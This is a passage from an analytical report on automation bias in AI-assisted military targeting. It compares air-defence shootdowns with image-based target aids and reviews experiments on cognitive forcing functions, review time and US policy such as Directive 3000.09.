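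The procedures that the military describes are much stronger than this, but they leave a gap. For Habsora, a related tool that suggests buildings and other objects, the IDF requires analysts to examine each suggestion independently in light of the sources behind it, and to use additional sources where relevant. An analyst who consults only the original sources is rechecking the same evidence, so a record that assigns a phone to the wrong man may mislead both the software and the analyst. An operator reviewing a "tank" label is better placed, because he or she can check the label against the image it is based on.

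Freedom to refuse is harder to observe. One of Abraham's sources recalled superiors shouting at officers to bring more targets. Officers under that pressure may be allowed to reject a target but face consequences for doing so. The IDF's separation of the officers who identify targets from the commander who approves the strike should help if the commander sees the evidence as well as the conclusion. Rejection rates offer a rough test. If 10 percent of targets are wrong and reviewers reject 1 percent, they are missing at least nine in ten of the mistakes, even if the rules allow them to reject more.

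Without feedback, reviewers cannot tell whether their approvals were correct. Abraham's senior source said that officers checked more carefully at first and stopped because the system was right most of the time. Once they stopped, they could no longer detect a fall in accuracy by checking. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with an aid that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. A good record therefore gives people a reason to stop checking, and they may keep trusting the aid because of that record after conditions have changed.

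An approval step alone guarantees only that somebody approved. An inquiry can use the approval to establish who was responsible, but needs evidence on the other four points to determine whether that person exercised any judgment.

### When the default should be to accept

Accepting an aid's output by default can still be right. People in the nine-country experiment got only 53 percent of the practice images right, so they would have done better by accepting every answer from an aid that was 80 percent accurate. One of the Israeli officers argued similarly that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, because the machine "did it coldly". Grief and exhaustion impair judgment, and a consistent aid could make fewer mistakes than the people it replaces.

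Delay can also do more harm than error. Suppose a battery has seconds to respond to what may be a missile. If it is a missile, holding fire will kill 50 people, and if it is a friendly aircraft, firing will kill two. With no time to check, firing leads to fewer expected deaths whenever the chance of a missile is above 2/52, or about 4 percent. A veto arrangement makes sense there, because if firing required approval, the battery would hold fire whenever the operator was slow.

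This reasoning applies poorly to a man asleep at home or a truck parked under trees. Waiting an hour for better evidence may lose the target, but it seldom leads to 50 deaths. Another of Abraham's sources defended the brief reviews by saying that junior militants did not justify an officer's time. That defense leaves out the other people in the house. Two sources said that the army allowed strikes expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for one junior militant. The IDF denies setting such limits by category and says that it assesses each strike individually.

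The case for a default also depends on current measurements showing that the aid outperforms the operators who would otherwise decide, on the same kind of target and at the threshold now in use. Someone has to keep checking a sample of its approved detections, since a figure from the second week of a war may be wrong by the sixth. The default can also differ from step to step. An aid that sends a drone for a closer look at every possible launcher wastes some fuel when it is wrong, so nobody needs to approve each flight. But a person should have to approve adding a vehicle with the same label to a strike list.

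## Cognitive forcing functions and deliberate friction

An operator can approve a strike list without thinking about any of the vehicles on it. A cognitive forcing function is an interface step that makes the operator think before accepting the decision aid's output, for example by requiring them to name an object before its label appears. Designers call the added effort friction.

Cognitive forcing functions come from medicine, where Pat Croskerry, a physician, described "cognitive forcing strategies" in 2003. Doctors often misdiagnose patients because they settle too early on a familiar pattern, not because they lack knowledge. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) gives checklists, "diagnostic time-outs" and requests to rule out an alternative as examples of forcing functions. These are used while the decision is being made, whereas a course on bias is taken beforehand.

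The medical results are mixed. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* reports that a checklist improved medical students' diagnoses of written cases, but that training in forcing strategies did not reduce students' errors in another experiment. In *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019) had doctors and students complete a checklist after each of ten cases, with questions about whether they were sure, what was missing, whether the opposite could be true and what the worst case was. They got an average of 2.8 cases right, compared with 3.1 for a group without the checklist, a difference that could be due to chance. The trial had 76 usable participants, fewer than half the number it needed. Doctors who tried the checklist in separate interviews liked it, but their approval doesn't show that it worked.

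### Seven designs

| Design | What the operator does | Mental step it should trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Judging first | Names the object before the label appears | Forming an independent opinion |
| Forced wait | Looks at the picture for a fixed time before the label appears | Making a guess to compare with the label |
| Output on request | Clicks to see the label | Deciding whether help is needed |
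| Required reason | Records the evidence for a decision | Searching the image for that evidence |
| Question from the system | Answers, for example, "What else could this be?" | Considering an alternative |
| Second reviewer | Asks a colleague who has not seen the first answer | Noticing and resolving a disagreement |
| Planted test cases | Reviews some detections with known answers among the real ones | Staying alert and learning from mistakes |

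The first three designs also remove one form of default acceptance, because the screen shows no machine answer when the operator starts to look. Any requirement to give a reason has to cover acceptances as well as rejections, or accepting becomes the easier choice. Airport security creates planted cases by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags.

### The 2021 experiment

Buçinca and colleagues tested three designs, in which people made their own decision before seeing the AI's suggestion, waited 30 seconds for it, or saw it only if they asked. The 199 participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. For each pictured meal, they picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavor. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 percent of the time.

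Participants worked without the AI, saw its suggestion at once with an explanation, or used one of the forcing designs. One version of the immediate suggestion also showed a confidence figure when the AI was unsure. Each participant tried two of the conditions, with 12 scored meals in each. The table gives percentages for the first choice, which was the ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing design |
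|---|---|---|---|
| Right choices, all meals | 42 | 56 | 57 |
| Right choices when the AI was wrong | 49 | 8 | 27 |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64 | 48 |

Forcing people to think cut their acceptance of wrong suggestions by a quarter, but they still did much worse on meals where the AI's suggestion was wrong than people who had no AI. For the complete decision, including the replacement, acceptance fell only from 30 to 26 percent, which could be due to chance. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show which is best.

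Accuracy over all the meals did not improve either. People did better when the AI was wrong, so they must have done worse when it was right. The figures in the table imply that their accuracy in those cases fell from about 72 to 67 percent. In every 100 meals, forcing prevented about four wrong acceptances and caused about four wrong rejections. That is worthwhile if wrong acceptances are five times as bad as wrong rejections, as they might be in targeting.

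Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, at 2.95 on a five-point scale compared with 2.64. They also trusted and liked these designs slightly less, but those differences were not significant. Across conditions, people who liked and trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. A unit that chooses an interface by asking operators which one they prefer may therefore choose the one they perform worst with when the AI is wrong.

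The benefit also varied with "need for cognition", a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. In the higher-scoring half of participants, acceptance of wrong suggestions fell from 77 to 57 percent. In the lower-scoring half, it fell from 50 to 37 percent, which was not statistically significant. Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing mostly helps people who already like to think hard. The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because correct first choices on the same meals rose by similar amounts in both groups, from 8 to 29 percent in the higher-scoring half and from 9 to 26 percent in the lower. The gap is clearer for the complete decision, where the higher-scoring half improved from 2 to 11 percent and the lower only from 3 to 6 percent.

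### Questions and explanations

*Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) compared six interface designs for decisions about meals for people with diabetes. (This is not the Chen who led the work on transparency.) Each design had 18 participants, who answered 20 questions. For each question, they answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw it again with the design's added feature.

Displaying the AI's confidence next to an estimate of the participant's own significantly improved accuracy. Having the AI ask questions to make people reflect did not significantly improve it, nor did having people enter their own confidence and guess the AI's. Chen and colleagues suggest that these last two approaches required too much effort.

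That explanation is possible, but the experiment is weak evidence that confidence displays work better than questions. With 18 people per group, it could easily have missed a real benefit, and a significant change in one group but not another does not show that the groups differ. The ratings don't strengthen the evidence, because the same figures appear in the paper's text as a loss of trust in the AI that asked questions and in its table as results for a chart of past performance.

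The wording of a question also matters. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plan and draft for a writing task. Questions about the plan's hidden assumptions reduced overreliance most, without adding to mental load. Questions about what would happen if a step changed were less effective, although people found them more helpful. Asking both kinds may have been no better than asking neither, or even worse. For a vehicle labelled "launcher", a question about assumptions might be "Which feature shows that this tube holds a missile?"

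Designers can also try to make people think by withholding part of an explanation. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports two experiments, in which 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. The full explanation of a short path may have helped because it is easy to check. Similarly, an operator would gain more from a close-up of the supposed missile tube than from a partial explanation they had to complete themselves.

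### Who should judge first

Judging first gives an operator an opinion to compare with the aid's, but the operator may still abandon it. In the diabetes experiment, everyone answered before seeing the AI's suggestion. When the AI was wrong, people who had started with the right answer abandoned it in 94 of 203 cases, or 46 percent. When the AI was right, people who had started with a wrong answer corrected it in 200 of 481 cases, or 42 percent. They were about as willing to follow bad advice as good. Overall accuracy rose from 65 to 68 percent, while the AI alone would have scored 78 percent.

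These figures do not show that judging first failed, because no group saw the AI's answer first, and such a group might have done worse. Buçinca and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people made better decisions when they answered before seeing the AI's recommendation.

Judging first also lets operators admit that they do not know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people in an experiment declined to answer about 35 percent of the time without AI advice and 1 percent of the time with it. Offering money for accuracy raised the rate with advice only to 7 percent, though it made people override wrong advice more often. An operator who sees the label "launcher" from the start may therefore never record that the picture was too poor to judge.

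Making people wait is a weaker substitute because they may still not form an opinion. In *Who Thinks First?*, Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026) asked 398 people to write a short essay. In one group, a chatbot would draft text only after the writer had stated a position and an argument for it. In another, the chatbot would draft text once a timer ran out, with the times copied from the first group. Of the 60 people whose timer ran out while they were writing, 38 had not yet stated a position and an argument, and 16 had written nothing.

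But writers still copied less when AI drafting was delayed. Copied text made up 47 percent of the average essay when drafting was available immediately, 27 percent when writers had to earn it, and 25 percent when a timer delayed it. Both restricted groups could talk to a tutoring version of the chatbot throughout, so the waiting alone may not explain the difference.

The second reviewer can also work independently. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) had a person and an AI judge each case separately, and a second person decide when they disagreed. In every dataset they compared, this was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice. They attribute this to people being poor at telling good advice from bad.

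Suppose operators classify vehicles as tanks or trucks correctly 75 percent of the time, the aid does so 80 percent of the time, and their errors are unrelated. Out of 100 vehicles, both classify 60 correctly, both misclassify five, and they disagree on 35. A second operator who is also right 75 percent of the time settles about 26 of the disagreements correctly, for a total of about 86.

For targeting, it may be better not to break the tie. If the unit nominates only vehicles on which the first operator and the aid agree, five labels in 65 are wrong, or 8 percent, instead of 14 percent, but the other 35 vehicles wait for better evidence. Camouflage that fools both the operator and the aid would cause more shared errors, which neither rule would catch.

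Judging before seeing the advice has been tried on a military task, the aircraft test with West Point cadets, but that test had no comparison group that saw the advice first. The experiments on waits, output on request and questions involved online workers, people choosing meals, and writers, none of whom faced an enemy trying to deceive them. Their results justify testing these designs for targeting but don't prove that they would work there.

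### One nomination, step by step

When an operator wants to nominate a vehicle labelled "launcher 0.89", it is too late to hide the label, because the operator probably chose the vehicle from the map because of it. A map with unlabelled boxes would solve that problem, but finding the launchers among 500 vehicles would then take far longer.

The nomination could instead go to a colleague who has not seen the label. The colleague sees the picture with a plain box around the vehicle and chooses "launcher", "truck", "something else" or "can't tell". The screen shows the aid's label, its score and the track's history only after the colleague has chosen. If the two answers differ, the colleague has to mark the feature that decides between them or send the nomination back for a better picture.

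The estimates below show how much time each design might add to one nomination. Only the figure for the wait comes from an experiment, so a unit would have to replace the others with its own timings.

| Design | Added time |
|---|---|
| Judging first | 10 seconds |
| Forced wait | 30 seconds |
| Output on request | 2 seconds |
| Required reason | 30 seconds |
| Question from the system | 15 seconds |
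| Second reviewer, judging without the label | 60 seconds of a colleague's time |
| Planted test cases, one per 20 nominations | 3 seconds on average |

Using all seven would add two and a half minutes, but making operators wait adds little if they already have to give an answer. The colleague's independent check probably offers the most for the time it takes. At a minute per target, checking 1,000 nominations would take about 17 hours of work, or an hour and 40 minutes for each of ten people. There would be time for this even at the pace of the first day of the war with Iran. A minute may be enough to tell a launcher from a truck, but not to establish who is using a building.

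### Matching the friction to the risk

Besides time, the main cost of friction is that operators reject correct labels. Let e be the chance that a label is wrong. Let c be the share of wrong labels that the extra step stops people from accepting, and r the share of right labels that it makes them reject. If accepting a wrong label is k times as bad as rejecting a right one, the step is worthwhile, leaving time aside, when

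kce > r(1 − e), or e > r / (r + kc).

In the 2021 experiment, c was about 0.16 and r about 0.05. With k = 1, the step helps overall only when more than 24 percent of labels are wrong. This fits the experiment's result, since the AI was wrong 25 percent of the time and the step produced no overall gain. The threshold drops to 6 percent with k = 5, and to 0.6 percent if a mistake could kill a family and k is 50. The values of c and r come from choices about food, but the pattern should hold more widely. When civilians may be nearby, friction is worth adding at a much higher score, and rejecting some correct labels is acceptable.

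*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) proposes "selective friction", in which a yellow flag appears only when the model is uncertain. This assumes the model's uncertainty is well calibrated. A flag alone may also be too weak. In the version of the meal task that showed the AI's confidence only when it was low, people did not do significantly better than with an explanation alone. Each warning sign should therefore lead to a different action.

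| Warning sign | What the operator has to do |
|---|---|
| Low score, or a close second class | Mark the feature that separates the two classes, or ask for a closer picture |
| Object unlike the training images | Send it to an analyst with the label hidden |
| Sensors disagree | Compare their pictures and check for an identity switch |
| Possible harm to civilians | Get an independent second review, with dated evidence of who uses the site, whatever the score |

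If 30 of 100 nominations show one of these signs and each needs two extra minutes, the checks take an hour. Checking all 100 would take three hours and 20 minutes. Buçinca and colleagues likewise suggest saving the most effective forcing steps for the few cases where they are likely to improve the decision.

Operators may wrongly come to treat a nomination without friction as one that somebody has cleared. For the school at Minab, only the last row of the table would have applied, and only if the system had access to a map that showed the school. A random sample of high-scoring nominations should therefore also go through the full check.

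### Habituation, workarounds and lost time

An operator who has answered "What else could this be?" 200 times may type "truck" without looking. The meal experiment took 15 minutes on average and the writing experiment about an hour, so neither could measure the effects of months of use. *Drag or Traction* (2026), a study of designers using AI to generate ideas, suggests that people tolerate less friction as their mental load increases, and recommends reducing the friction during a session. In targeting, this would remove checks when tired operators need them most. Limiting the friction to fewer cases, or replacing the operator with a rested one, would be safer.

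Planted cases can show whether a check is becoming less effective. If operators catch 60 percent of planted wrong labels in the first week and 30 percent in the fourth, the check needs changing. The software must remove every planted case before it can leave the review screen, because a fictional launcher on a real target board would be worse than no test. Operators may also dismiss a strange but real detection as another test, so they should have to report strange detections even when they suspect a test.

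Others will find ways around the step. The doctors with the checklist did not take significantly longer than those without it, and O'Sullivan and Schofield wonder whether they just clicked through it. An operator who has to type a reason can get past the form just as easily by writing "looks like a launcher". Asking the operator to click on the missile tube is better, because a supervisor can later check whether there was a tube at that spot.

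Friction can also lead to deaths when a unit is under attack. A 30-second wait would have used half of the minute that the Patriot crew had to decide about the Tornado. Su and colleagues cite an experiment in which early access to an AI helped people think critically under time pressure but could impair their thinking when they had enough time. This supports dropping the extra steps for an incoming missile and keeping them for a building that planners chose days earlier. If the target is a launcher that may drive away within minutes, the operator has time for a ten-second judgment before the label appears but may not have time to write a reason.

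## Display design compared with training, tempo and command rules

An operator who has to judge each vehicle before seeing its label can still approve the wrong ones if a commander wants 200 more targets by evening, or if instructors have taught that the software is always right. Training, pace of work and command rules might matter more than the screen. That would weaken the main argument for learning from air defense. The argument is that misleading displays helped cause the shootdowns of 1988 and 2003, and that similar failures are likely because interfaces for machine-learning detections share the features that misled those crews.

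### Training and trust in the Patriot units

Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, mostly blames how the Army used Patriot and trained its crews. Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operated at lower altitudes, where tracks were much easier to misclassify, and under the guidance at its introduction in 1984, crews were not supposed to use the automatic mode. That guidance changed after the 1991 Gulf War, in which crews had used the mode against Iraqi Scud missiles. The Army then cut training and staffed the consoles with less experienced people. Crews practiced set drills and learned to trust the system without question.

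Hawley warned about relying on the automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper. An Army investigator later told him that the paper "predicted everything that happened" to Patriot in 2003. That makes his explanation more convincing than one devised after the accidents, though he says his field can predict the kinds of error much better than their number.

Design is also part of Hawley's account. The automatic mode was nearly all-or-nothing, with few points where a crew could influence the computer's actions. According to Central Command's summary, the command center ordered the launch that killed the Navy pilot, but Hawley describes a misunderstanding about this mode. After the Tornado incident, units had kept their launchers on standby so that commanders could take a second look. When the false missile appeared, the officer in charge ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only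 to prepare them. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired.

Hawley writes that the officer either did not know about the mode or forgot it under pressure. Better training might have helped, but so might a warning on the console that readying the launchers would fire them.

Hawley also doubts that training can solve the whole problem. The general who asked for his assessment described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks it is unreasonable to expect anyone to watch a system for that long and then step in reliably. The Army started teaching crews to question the system's classifications after 2003, but he reports that similar errors still occurred in tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

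### Patriot and Aegis under different rules

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares Patriot with Aegis, the combat system on the Vincennes. Operators can let either system identify tracks and fire without human input, or do these steps themselves. The Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement Patriot's default. The Navy had several qualified sailors identify each track, and its training manual warned that the IFF equipment could malfunction. The study concludes that organizations can build automation bias into similar technology through doctrine, training and staffing.

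The comparison shows that two services can run similar machines very differently. It does not show how much those differences affected the number of accidents, because both systems shot down friendly or civilian aircraft, their missions differed, and the study does not compare how many tracks each handled. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita exclude time pressure from their scope, although both the Patriot and the Vincennes crews had very little time.

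The default remained even when people made the decision. The 1991 Navy manual told crews that if time was short and they got no correct IFF reply, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". Three years earlier, the Vincennes crew had entered the airliner as an assumed enemy. A rule like this puts a hostile label on the screen no matter how well the symbol is designed.

Command decisions also affected how reliable Patriot's missile symbol was. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* points out that automating the defense would have made more sense if Iraq had launched heavy missile attacks. In the earlier example, one wrong label per 4,000 sorties produced about ten false missiles alongside nine real ones. If Iraq had fired 500 missiles, about 98 percent of the symbols would have been right. The same software and display deserved much less trust in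 the actual war, and commanders knew more than console crews about how many missiles Iraq was firing.

### Why the causes cannot be divided into shares

The Defense Science Board, which criticized Patriot's protocols as well as its displays, used the "Swiss cheese" model, in which an accident happens only when several safeguards fail together. Suppose the display shows a wrong label without any sign of doubt on 2 percent of tracks, crews fail to catch half of these, and the firing rules let half of the remainder through. Then

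0.02 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.005,

so five tracks in 1,000 end in a wrong shot. Halving any one of the three figures halves the result, and reducing any one to zero prevents every accident. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether the display caused 30 or 60 percent of the problem. Displays can have been a real cause even if the Army's training was the worse failing.

The causes may also share an origin in procurement. In *Machine Failing*, Ding (2024) examines four cases, including the Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns, and finds that choices by procurement officials and contractors were central to how software added to the risk. If operators first try a system in its final tests, the interface is often confusing and it is too late to change the basic design. Hawley describes the same problem in Patriot's development. Crews then need extra training to work around a design that earlier trials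 with operators could have improved.

### Radar tracks compared with pictures

The evidence supports the claim that displays were one of several causes of the shootdowns. Whether the new targeting interfaces are similar enough to air-defense displays to repeat their errors depends on what operators can check, how much time they have, and how the software classifies objects.

A Patriot crew could not see the aircraft and had only a symbol, some numbers and the lack of a transponder reply. An operator who sees "tank" beside a box on an image can look at the vehicle and may notice at once that it is a tractor. This is the best reason to expect fewer errors from image-based aids, but it holds only if the operator opens the image and the image shows enough to settle the question. Image-based aids help much less when the vehicle fills a few pixels, when a planner sees only a symbol on a map, or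 when the question is who uses a building.

Patriot used fixed, written criteria to identify anti-radiation missiles, so the British inquiry could read them and find that they were too broad. An instructor could also have taught crews which friendly flight paths would meet them. A learned model such as a neural network has no such list, and its developers may not know which unfamiliar vehicles it will classify as launchers until somebody tests it on them. But it does produce a score for every class, so if designers calibrate those scores, they can show more evidence of doubt than a yes-or-no rule provides.

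The largest difference between targeting and air defense is the time available. Planners can take days over a fixed site, and waiting for another picture seldom puts their own lives at risk. Someone deciding whether to strike a launcher that may drive away within minutes is closer to the Patriot crew's position. Extra time removes the excuse for accepting information by default, but it does not stop people from doing so. The false record of the Minab school, for example, lasted for years.

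The boredom problem Hawley describes also applies to only some targeting jobs. It affects someone watching hours of drone video for a rare vehicle, but a reviewer with a queue of nominations has the opposite problem of too many decisions.

The air-defense cases therefore help identify faults to look for in a new interface, but they are a poor guide to how often it will fail. Categorical labels and hidden history can mislead people whether or not they are rushed, though these faults should lead to fewer wrong decisions when the picture is clear and the operator has time to study it.

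### What 1,000 targets in a day says about review time

The strike rate on the first day of the Iran war doesn't show whether targeting officers were under as much pressure as a Patriot crew. CSIS describes the strikes on more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours as a tenfold increase over what was possible before the Maven Smart System, but doesn't explain the baseline. A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one about every 86 seconds, but this doesn't measure how long anyone spent reviewing each target.

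The average review time is

(number of reviewers × hours each worked) / number of targets reviewed.

The published number of strikes is compatible with very different review times per target. If 20 people, the size of the 18th Airborne Corps' cell, had reviewed all 1,000 targets in one ten-hour shift, each target would have got 12 minutes of one person's time. If 100 analysts had worked ten-hour days for the 30 days before the war, each target would have got 30 hours. The number of targets reviewed is also unknown, because it includes rejected ones. If the 100 analysts had considered 3,000 candidates, the average would fall to ten hours.

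An average can also hide the cases that matter most. If 900 fixed sites got ten hours each and 100 mobile vehicles got five minutes each, the average would be about nine hours, even though a tenth of the targets got only five minutes.

Oliverio reports that critics at a hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026 warned that AI-assisted targeting may move faster than people can authenticate. The military could test this with logs of when each reviewer opened a target, what evidence they looked at, and when the decision followed. For a fixed site such as the Minab school, the rate of fire on the first day matters less than the schedule for checking the whole target list beforehand.

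Staffing affects that schedule too. The New Republic's *Hegseth Swapped Key Pentagon Office for AI Before Iran War*, citing The Intercept, reports that the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shrank from 40 people to nine in early 2025. A defense official called Maven a "better layer of protection" for civilians. Software could do some of the center's work, such as comparing target records with maps, but it can't make up for missing reviewers if a person has to investigate each flag it raises.

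### What US rules require of an interface

The main US policy on autonomy in weapons is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. FAS's *Weapons Autonomy* says the directive aims to reduce failures that could lead to unintended engagements and lists failures of human-machine interaction among their causes. According to Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023), the directive covers semi-autonomous weapons, such as remotely operated armed drones, as well as autonomous ones. Garamone's *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapon System Directive* (2023) reports that the 2023 revision left the core of the directive unchanged.

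The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of judgment over the use of force. The interface must be readily understandable to trained operators, give them clear feedback on the system's status, and provide clear procedures for turning functions on and off. The last two requirements address the kind of confusion that Hawley describes in the Navy jet's shootdown. All three would allow a plain yellow box marked "tank" even when "truck" scored almost as high, because operators can readily understand the box.

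The directive probably does not cover decision-support software that is not part of a weapon. Maven recommends targets and weapons, and a person orders the strike. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the chain of software that leads to a strike as a weapon system in its own right, which would require changing the definition. Under the current definition, the directive could cover a detection model in an armed drone's controls but not the same model on a planner's map, although the planner's mistake could kill just as many people.

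A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and to review it every year. The 2023 version appears to be the latest public one. In a letter to the defense secretary, Senator Ruben Gallego worried that a hurried revision might shorten testing or limit the judgment of commanders and operators, and asked what the Pentagon would do to reduce those risks (Gallego, 2026). The revision could also help if it extended the interface requirements to targeting platforms and required evidence that operators can detect wrong labels.

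Broader guidance does apply to decision-support tools. In 2021, the Pentagon issued a memo with six tenets for responsible AI, including real-time monitoring. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a Government Accountability Office review of ten AI projects, some of which identify targets. Officials on four projects said their requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor their projects after deployment. Some projects were at an early stage, and the sample was small, at ten of more than 300. But the review's director noted that the tenets are "a memo", not a department instruction, so a program can depart from them without breaking a rule.

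The military's targeting doctrine may influence how people use Maven more than display design does. The Pentagon revised the doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, says the new text envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The Pentagon expects AI to increase the tempo of operations, and the doctrine notes the need for ethical guidelines but contains none. Mail.ru's *Bloomberg* adds that the doctrine warns against relying too much on AI output without human control. The Pentagon says that a person is always in the loop for critical decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

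The phrase about AI initiating actions describes a possible future, not current practice. If it meant that strikes went ahead unless someone stopped them, the rule itself would make acceptance the default. A better screen might help reviewers catch more mistakes among the nominations they got to, but strikes on the rest would go ahead unchecked.

### Whether to fix displays, training or tempo first

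*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues for starting with design. It calls brittleness and opacity "upstream design problems, not operator problems" and argues that the conditions for oversight are largely set once a system is fielded. That is truer of a missile battery than of a software platform such as Maven, to which the Pentagon and Palantir made dozens of changes within months of the Minab strike.

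One reason to start with display design is that software is easy to change. If Maven has about 80,000 users, one update can show all of them the age of a record, while giving each an extra hour of training would take 80,000 hours of their time. Training also cannot teach people to notice a runner-up class or an old label that the screen does not show. If Hawley is right that people are poor at supervising automation, telling them to be vigilant will achieve little.

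An operator also needs time and permission to act on what the display shows. The Israeli officer who described 20-second reviews would have gained little from a longer record of each target. Before the Iran strikes, commanders reportedly overrode warnings about old intelligence. The same problem occurred at a higher level when the Army had Hawley's 1992 warning and did not act on it.

Which change should come first depends on why operators miss errors, and a unit can find out by testing different displays at different time limits. Suppose it plants 100 wrong labels in an exercise. With the current display, operators catch 30 of them at one minute per target and 40 at ten minutes. With a display that adds the model's second-choice class and the label's history, they catch 35 at one minute and 75 at ten. The new display alone adds five catches, extra time alone adds ten, and both together add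 45. If the unit tested the new display only at its usual pace of one minute per target, it would wrongly conclude that the display hardly mattered. Repeating the exercise with operators who have practiced on difficult cases would show how much training adds.
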